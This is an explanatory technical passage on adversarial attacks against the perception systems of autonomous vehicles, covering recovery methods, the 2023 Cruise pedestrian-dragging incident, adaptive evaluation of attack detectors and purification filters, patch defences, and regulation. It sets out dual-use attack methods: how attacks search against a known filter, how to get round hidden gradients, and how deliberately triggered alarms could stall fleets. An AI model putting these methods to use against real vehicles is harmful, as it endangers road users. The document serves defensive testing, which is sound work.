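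The software can also move the vehicle to test whether a sensor is under attack. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes an algorithm that continually updates the probability that each sensor is under attack and disables the suspect ones. If the evidence about a sensor remains inconclusive, the algorithm makes a small control movement, chosen to make the position estimates with and without that sensor differ as much as possible. In a car, this might be a slight turn of the wheel to check which sensors' readings match the turn. There is little room to do this safely on a narrow street with cyclists.

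*SpecGuard* (2024) trains its recovery method by trial and error, rewarding it for following the rules of the vehicle's mission. Earlier methods prioritized fast recovery and ignored these rules. On simulated vehicles, SpecGuard recovered twice as often as five earlier methods and followed the rules five times as well. On real robotic vehicles, it used 13.6 to 15.3 percent of the processor's time.

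The newest of these methods comes from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, and covers adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Its trigger uses a standard formula for how drivers follow one another. The formula gives the acceleration from the gap, the car's speed and the difference in speed, and the software computes how sensitive the acceleration is to each of the three. For the gap, the sensitivity is

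β₁ = 2ζ·s*² / s³

where ζ is the maximum acceleration, s* the gap the driver would want and s the gap that the sensor reports. For a car at 10 metres a second behind another at the same speed, with a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s², a minimum gap of 2 metres and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, s* is 17 metres. A reported gap of 20 metres gives β₁ = 0.072. If an attacker makes the sensor report 40 metres, β₁ falls to 0.009.

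The software uses the lowest and highest values of each sensitivity during attack-free driving as fixed limits, and starts the recovery as soon as one value falls outside them. If the limits for β₁ were 0.03 and 0.15, the reading of 40 metres would trigger the recovery. A reading of 25 metres would give a β₁ of 0.037, which is within the limits, so the car would move closer to the car ahead.

During recovery, one neural network estimates the true gap and speeds from the last few readings, and a second sets the car's next speed. The second network learns to imitate attack-free driving, first from clean data, then from noisy data. According to Yang and colleagues, TRACER triggered reliably in six attack scenarios and recovered more accurately and safely than earlier methods.

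The alarm limits come from simulated steady-state driving, so on a real street, a taxi that cuts in sharply might trigger a recovery even though the readings are correct. The networks could also have trouble with a real attack because they were trained on random noise, which represents designed attacks poorly. If an attack lasts long enough, every reading they use is false.

### The robotaxi that pulled over

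Engineers call the safe state a vehicle reaches at the end of a fallback a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the risk need not be minimal. He examines a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 that involved no attack on the sensors.

A human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise (2024) filed with California's regulators an investigation that it had commissioned, including a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. These are the main events, with speeds and distances converted:

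| Time from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | She landed in the car's lane, 6.6 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 s | The car began to steer and brake |
| 0 s | It hit her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 s | It came to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It started to move again, to pull over |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggered a fault response |
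| 8.8 s | It stopped for good, after dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h |

The software detected the collision but got its location wrong. It located impacts by looking up where the sensors had last tracked the object. The car's own body hid most of the woman from the LiDAR sensors, which could detect only her raised leg, and the software classified the collision as a side impact. Its response to a side impact was to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software rejected the spot as a place to stop.

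The car moved again after the collision because its software had the pedestrian's position wrong. The cause was not a failure to recognise her as a person, since after a collision the software treated every unidentified object as a pedestrian. A side camera showed her legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them. The car stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others.

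Cruise had a graded response to faults, with five levels. At the first, the car kept driving until the end of its shift. At the second, it finished its trip under stricter limits and went back for repair. At the third, it pulled over. At the fourth, it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as junctions, and at the fifth, it stopped quickly in its lane. The levels were based on how well the car could still drive and did not account for whether someone was lying under it. If someone was, the fifth response was the right one even if the car had no faults.

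Koopman argues that the car should have waited for its remote staff, who connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. He suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to clear the lane quickly because of criticism over earlier robotaxis that had blocked traffic. That is a guess about motive, but a car that waits in its lane does obstruct other traffic, and Cruise had given priority to moving the car.

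Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that the car would have stayed where it was, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in 10 to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven just over five million miles, so ordinary driving was unlikely to have exposed the fault.

Pulling over in response to an alarm has the same weakness, and possibly a worse one. The car has to change lanes, check for cyclists and find a free stretch of kerb using sensors it now has reason to doubt. Stopping in the lane requires much less information. This will often be the better choice in slow traffic when a pedestrian may be close to the car, but on a fast road a stationary car is itself a hazard.

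### Alarms as a weapon

An attacker can stop cars by making the filter reject readings, which is usually easier than getting a false reading past it. Zhang and colleagues rate errors by intensity, precision and continuity. A high-intensity error goes well beyond ordinary faults, so a filter will notice it. This normally works against the attacker, but an attacker who wants to trigger the alarm can use crude interference. Scattering noise across a LiDAR sweep takes much less control than creating a convincing phantom object.

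A stricter filter makes it easier to stop cars by deliberately setting off their alarms. So does programming a car to stop at every alarm, because it will stop within range of the jammer, where the alarm never clears. A patch in view of a camera can have the same effect without a power supply. If 20 cars stop at once and a single remote operator needs two minutes for each, the last one stands in the road for 40 minutes. Koopman cites a news report from August 2023 of a long line of stalled Cruise robotaxis clogging streets in San Francisco's North Beach. Nothing suggests sabotage, but the incident illustrates how stopping many cars at once can affect traffic.

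An attacker can also trigger an alarm to prepare a second attack. If jamming the LiDAR makes the car rely on its cameras alone, an adversarial patch that sensor fusion would have caught may work. Most of the attacks described in this reference aim to get false readings accepted, so there is little evidence on how cars would cope with an attacker who wants readings rejected.

Slowing down is a better defence than stopping, as long as the remaining sensors can support it. At 20 km/h, a car leaves a 100-metre stretch in 18 seconds, and its alarm then clears by itself. The operator can also compare alarms across the fleet. If one car raises alarms all over the city, it probably has a faulty sensor. If many cars raise them at the same corner, something there is probably the cause, and the operator can send other cars around it. Traffic would also keep moving if cars ignored repeated alarms, but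 an attacker could then set off harmless alarms until the cars stopped responding, and follow them with a real attack.

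## Testing filters against attackers who know them

A filter's test results apply only to the attacks in the test. A high detection rate against patches or phantoms designed without the filter in mind does not show that the filter will stop an attacker who has studied it. In an adaptive evaluation, the testers study the filter themselves and design attacks to evade it.

Most attacks on neural networks use gradients. For each pixel, the gradient gives the amount by which the network's output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker shifts every pixel a little in the useful direction, computes the gradient again and repeats this, often thousands of times. An adaptive attacker includes the filter in the search and looks for the altered image that minimises

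size of the change + c·(distance from the wrong answer + excess alarm score)

The distance measures how far the network's output is from the answer the attacker wants. The excess is how far the filter's alarm score is above its threshold, or zero if there is no alarm. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten published methods for detecting attacked images. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photos. One method trained a second network, alongside the digit classifier, to separate attacked digits from clean ones. It caught 98 percent of attacks by attackers who were unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the two networks into a single function and attacked that, fooling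 both every time with changes only about 13 percent larger than before.

Against attackers with full knowledge, five of the ten methods added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on the simple digits.

One smoothing filter averages over blocks of 3 × 3 pixels. In tests, it corrected 80 percent of the attacks that had only just succeeded. But image networks perform the same kind of calculation, so an attacker can treat the filter as one more layer of the network. Attacks designed this way needed no larger changes to the image than attacks on the unfiltered network.

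Another method ran the network 30 times with random units switched off and raised an alarm if the answers varied, much like the uncertainty estimate in the modified OpenPilot. The first adaptive attack on it failed and made the defence look strong, since the detector still caught 60 percent of the altered images. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to a badly scaled formula in their own attack. They rewrote the formula to fool many random versions of the network at once, and the attack then succeeded 98 percent of the time. The method forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10, but they were still invisible.

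### Filters that hide the gradient

A filter can also appear strong because it stops the attacker's search from working. For example, rounding to 16 brightness levels turns all pixel values from 94 to 110 into 102, so a small change within that range has no effect on the output. The gradient is then zero, which leaves the usual search method with no direction to follow, even though successful attacks still exist.

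Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which defences hide gradients, and a remedy for each:

- Steps such as rounding make the gradient zero or wrong. The attacker runs the real filter but computes the gradient as if the filter had left the image unchanged.
- Random changes make each gradient different. The attacker averages over many random draws.
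- Long chains of calculations make the gradient vanish or become enormous. The attacker restates the problem so that the search avoids the chain.

The first remedy works because most filters are meant to leave a clean image nearly as it was. In the notation used earlier, with f for the model, g for the filter and z = g(y) for the filtered image, the attacker assumes that

gradient of f(g(y)) with respect to y ≈ gradient of f at z

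Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences presented at a leading machine-learning conference as secure against attackers with full knowledge of them. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the team broke six of those completely and the other partially. A version of robust training, which does not hide gradients, kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

They also list signs that a test has run into hidden gradients:

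- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one that takes many steps.
- Attackers without access to the network do better than those with full access.
- Random guessing finds successful attacks that the gradient search missed.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the changes, although the attacker could then replace the whole image.

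Almost none of the defences published by 2017 had undergone adaptive testing, but by 2020 nearly all new ones had. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they examined. The developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones in the original papers and used only known techniques, but no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this kind of test. A carmaker therefore can't run a standard set of attacks on its filter and treat a pass as proof that the filter is secure.

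### Newer tests of image purification

The simple camera filters do no better in recent tests. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression and added noise on images of online shop pages that AI agents had to read, and measured accuracy as the share of answers that stayed correct under attack.

| Filter | Attacker unaware of the filter | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|
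| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |

The test used only 60 pages, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop is far larger than the margin of error. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives a likely reason. Blurring and JPEG compression change an image so little that an attacker who assumes the image is unchanged is nearly correct. Diffusion purification changes it much more, so attacks based on that assumption work poorly.

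Diffusion filters hide gradients in two ways, through randomness and through a long chain of steps. According to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), this is why AutoAttack, a widely used set of test attacks, tends to overestimate their strength. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) attributes the overestimates to inaccurate gradients and to tests that give the attacker only one random run of the filter. Its attack makes broad, gradual changes that resemble natural variation in an image, which a denoiser tends to leave in place. *TARO* (2026) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 and reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion filters to 0 percent. The filter that *TARO* proposes held up better, but the attack was not designed to beat it.

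*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) also warns that a single trial understates the risk when an attacker can try again. A patch beside the road gives the attacker a new try with every frame. If a randomized filter stops the patch 90 percent of the time, independently in each frame, the patch has an 88 percent chance of getting through at least once in 20 frames. These repeated tries matter most for a car that acts on a single detection.

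Thorough tests of diffusion filters take a lot of computing time. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a successful attack on one that ran for two days on two data-centre graphics cards, even though the test began with only 64 correctly classified images. After 100 rounds, the worst-case accuracy was 14.1 percent, or nine of the 64 images. Another attack in the study used about 2,000 hours of graphics-card time, and the team did not pursue it. A small research group may not have enough computing power to run a test strong enough to break its own filter.

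### Eleven patch filters compared

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven patch defences on detecting people who carry a patch, using 94 kinds of patch and eleven detectors. The table shows average precision for people, on a scale from 0 to 100, against patches designed without regard to the filter. The last column summarises the adaptive tests.

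| Filter | Mean precision | Worst case | Against adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | not listed | |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | easily bypassed |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | relatively robust |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 | bypassed by smoother patches |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | largely unaffected |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | weaker than some other filters |

PAD uses a large segmentation model to find areas of an image that don't belong. It looks like the best choice for a car whose attackers know its filter, but it takes about 30 seconds per image. In photos of printed patches, it did worse than several other filters because it often mistook people for patches and removed them from the image, which is dangerous in a city.

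Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to its complex segmentation model, which makes gradients hard for an attacker to use. They say DIFFender, a diffusion-based patch filter, also resists fairly well because of its randomness. Both explanations describe hidden gradients, so by the standards of Athalye and colleagues, both filters should be tested against a stronger attack before anyone relies on them.

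The explanation of why Jedi should resist attackers who know about it is more convincing. Jedi detects disorder in the image, and an attacker who makes a patch more orderly also makes it weaker. But Wu and colleagues found a smooth stop-sign patch that succeeded more often with Jedi than without it.

The results of the comparison also depend heavily on the choice of patches. SAC achieved a precision of only 4.2 against AdvCloak, a pattern for clothing, but reached 71.3 after retraining on a wide range of other patches. Adyolo, another filter that learns to recognise patches, improved only from 18.3 to 22.4 with the same retraining. Against a second clothing pattern, AdvTshirt, Adyolo scored only 8.2 before retraining and SAC scored 34.3. Both filters scored above 50 against each of the other five attacks tested, so a test limited to those five would have missed their weakness against clothing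 patterns.

A filter's accuracy in locating patches is a poor substitute for measuring whether the car's detector still finds the person, which is the result that matters. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them.

Ordinary tests can also make certified filters look worse than they are. Against one common patch attack on YOLOv3, NutNet scored 87.4 and ObjectSeeker, a certified filter, scored 69.2. But an attacker who targets NutNet can lower its score, while ObjectSeeker's guarantee holds against any attacker within the stated limits, though it covers only some of the objects.

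### Patches that work on unfamiliar detectors

Keeping a detector secret offers a carmaker limited protection, as Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. They designed one patch against two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and then tested it on a third, SSD. On COCO photos, SSD's precision was 56.9 with a plain grey patch and 32.1 with the designed one. The attack was stronger when the team included SSD in the design alongside YOLOv5, lowering SSD's precision to 21.0.

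Zhu and colleagues also put patches on trucks in the CARLA simulator and printed some for real scenes. They show pictures of these trials but report no success rates, and they tested no filters. An attacker could use the same approach against several likely filters at once, but this study doesn't show how well that would work.

### Rounds of attack and hardening

After a carmaker improves its defence, an attacker can design a new patch against it. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) repeated this cycle with the YOLOv10 detector in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*. They designed a patch that hides people, retrained the detector on images containing the patch, and then designed a new patch against the retrained detector, continuing for up to five rounds of retraining.

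Retraining hardly affected precision on clean images, which stayed at 0.58 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every hardened detector also did better than the original against the first patch. But later patches were generally more damaging, and hardening only partly restored performance against them.

In one version of the experiment, the detector trained on only three patches, all from the latest round, and then did worse against the previous round's patches than its predecessor had. Training on all earlier patches as well largely solved this problem. A test of an updated defence should therefore include old attacks as well as new ones.

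Bayer and colleagues also tried the later patches, which were designed against hardened detectors, on 21 ordinary YOLO models, and some of the patches affected these models more than the first patch did. Designing one patch took about 3.5 hours on a high-end consumer graphics card, while a carmaker has to retrain and test a new model and distribute it to its whole fleet to respond.

Bayer and colleagues studied robust training, so their results do not directly measure how well any filter performs, but SAC and other filters that learn from examples of patches could go through the same cycle. The experiment covered only one class of object, and five rounds are too few to tell whether either side eventually wins.

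### What a sound test reports

Many of the filters described earlier have good results on some of the following points and none on others.

| What to report | Example of why it matters |
|---|---|
| The attacker's knowledge | AdROD's strongest attackers knew its design but not its random numbers |
| The attacker's limits | CARLO assumes about 200 false points, and attackers have since injected thousands |
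| An attack designed against the filter | PercepGuard flagged only 2.8% of cases in FlyTrap's adaptive attack |
| Performance on clean data | LGS lowered a detector's precision by 9 points |
| False alarms | ADoPT flagged 4.5% of clean sweeps |
| Delay on the car's own computer | PAD needs about 30 seconds per image |
| Results on unseen sensors and places | CARLO flagged 47% of clean sweeps from a LiDAR with fewer rows |

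Carlini and Wagner recommend testing a filter against three attackers: one who is unaware of the filter, one who knows its type but not its exact settings, and one who knows everything. The second is probably the most realistic for a car on the road, but the third is still worth testing because an attacker can buy a car and examine its software.

They also ask developers to report the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. This makes it possible to compare filters, but a filter that checks ten frames a second would raise 360 false alarms an hour at that rate. For driving, the detection rate at one false alarm per hour, or even per thousand hours, would be more useful.

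Publishing the software lets others look for attacks that the developers missed. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten methods in their 2017 study because those methods came without code. By 2020, developers had published their code or provided it on request for all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined.

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues propose a score for defences in autonomous systems that covers speed, adaptability to new threats, ease of interpretation and use of computing resources. The score helps compare how practical defences are, but because it is a single number, a fast, efficient filter could score well and still be of little use if an informed attacker can always get past it.

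### From single frames to real cars

Tests on single frames need few resources, so researchers can repeat them thousands of times. They are the best way to search for weaknesses, but they don't show whether the car would brake, steer or carry on.

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested a complete driving system against well-known, representative attacks that hide stop signs from a detector. None of these attacks made the system violate a traffic rule.

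The patch in AdROD's outdoor test had no effect beyond 12 metres, which helps explain how this can happen. To stop at a comfortable 3 m/s², a car travelling at 36 km/h must start braking about 17 metres from the sign, when its detector can still recognise it. If the tracker retains the sign, the car can stop correctly even though the patch hides the sign in every later frame.

A filter that lowers an attack's success rate on single frames may therefore prevent no violations, because the attack would not have caused any. But the result does not guarantee safety. Wang's team designed a new attack that accounted for the car's motion and the sign's apparent size, and it caused many more violations. An adaptive attack on a filter should likewise target the car's behaviour, not just the detector.

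Closed-loop simulation, in which the car's actions change what its sensors receive next, can show how an attack affects the car's driving. It can also expose harm from the filter, such as late braking or broken tracks. However, Khan and colleagues point out that common simulators, including CARLA, have no built-in way to model physical attacks realistically. To simulate an infrared laser, the software would have to model weather, the camera's sensitivity to different wavelengths and how its pixels overload. To simulate false LiDAR pulses, it would have to model their timing, the spread of the beam and the sensor's own processing. If the simulation leaves out these effects, a filter may pass or fail for reasons that would not apply on a real street.

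Physical trials include all of them, but they need closed tracks, safety drivers and specially equipped cars. Of the 48 attack studies in Khan and colleagues' survey, only 15 included real-world tests, and even fewer covered varied weather and light.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie, Sato and colleagues (2025) tested published sign attacks on commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but most did not work on other cars, and overall success was much lower than earlier research suggested. One likely reason is that many of the cars, unlike research models, store a sign's location after detecting it.

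When a car remembers the signs it has detected, hiding a real sign becomes harder and adding a false one becomes easier. Suppose a sign is in view for 40 frames, the frames are independent, and the car remembers a sign after detecting it once. An attack that hides a real sign in 95 percent of frames hides it from the car only 13 percent of the time, because it has to succeed in all 40. An attack that creates a false sign in just 5 percent of frames succeeds 87 percent of the time. A filter for such a car would have to be much stricter about false signs than about hidden ones, and testers could not see this from an average success rate per frame.

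The trials on commercial cars show that a filter's developer should measure its benefit on the complete product, with the product's tracking and memory running. They don't show whether adding a filter would help, since outsiders cannot install one in a closed system.

### Evidence for regulators

Different safety standards cover accidental and deliberate errors. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, such as a camera that cannot cope with glare. Developers who follow it are expected to look for such situations and to test both known and unknown ones. The standard does not cover cyberattacks, so a laser aimed at the camera is outside its scope.

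UN Regulation No. 155 requires a carmaker to have a certified process for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, and test whether its protective measures work. The regulation lists forged satellite signals and manipulated sensor information among the threats, but it does not specify how many attacks a filter must stop or require the adaptive evaluations described here. The approval authority has to judge whether the carmaker's own tests are sufficient.

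ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It calls for an argument, backed by evidence, that the AI is safe enough for its task. As a publicly available specification, it has a lower status than a full ISO standard. The text that UN negotiators drafted for automated driving systems takes a similar approach, with a safety case from the manufacturer, audits, track and road tests, and monitoring after the vehicles enter service.

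An adaptive evaluation would fit into any of these safety arguments, but none of the four documents sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum false-alarm rate for adversarial inputs. Two carmakers could therefore meet the same requirements with very different evidence about their filters.
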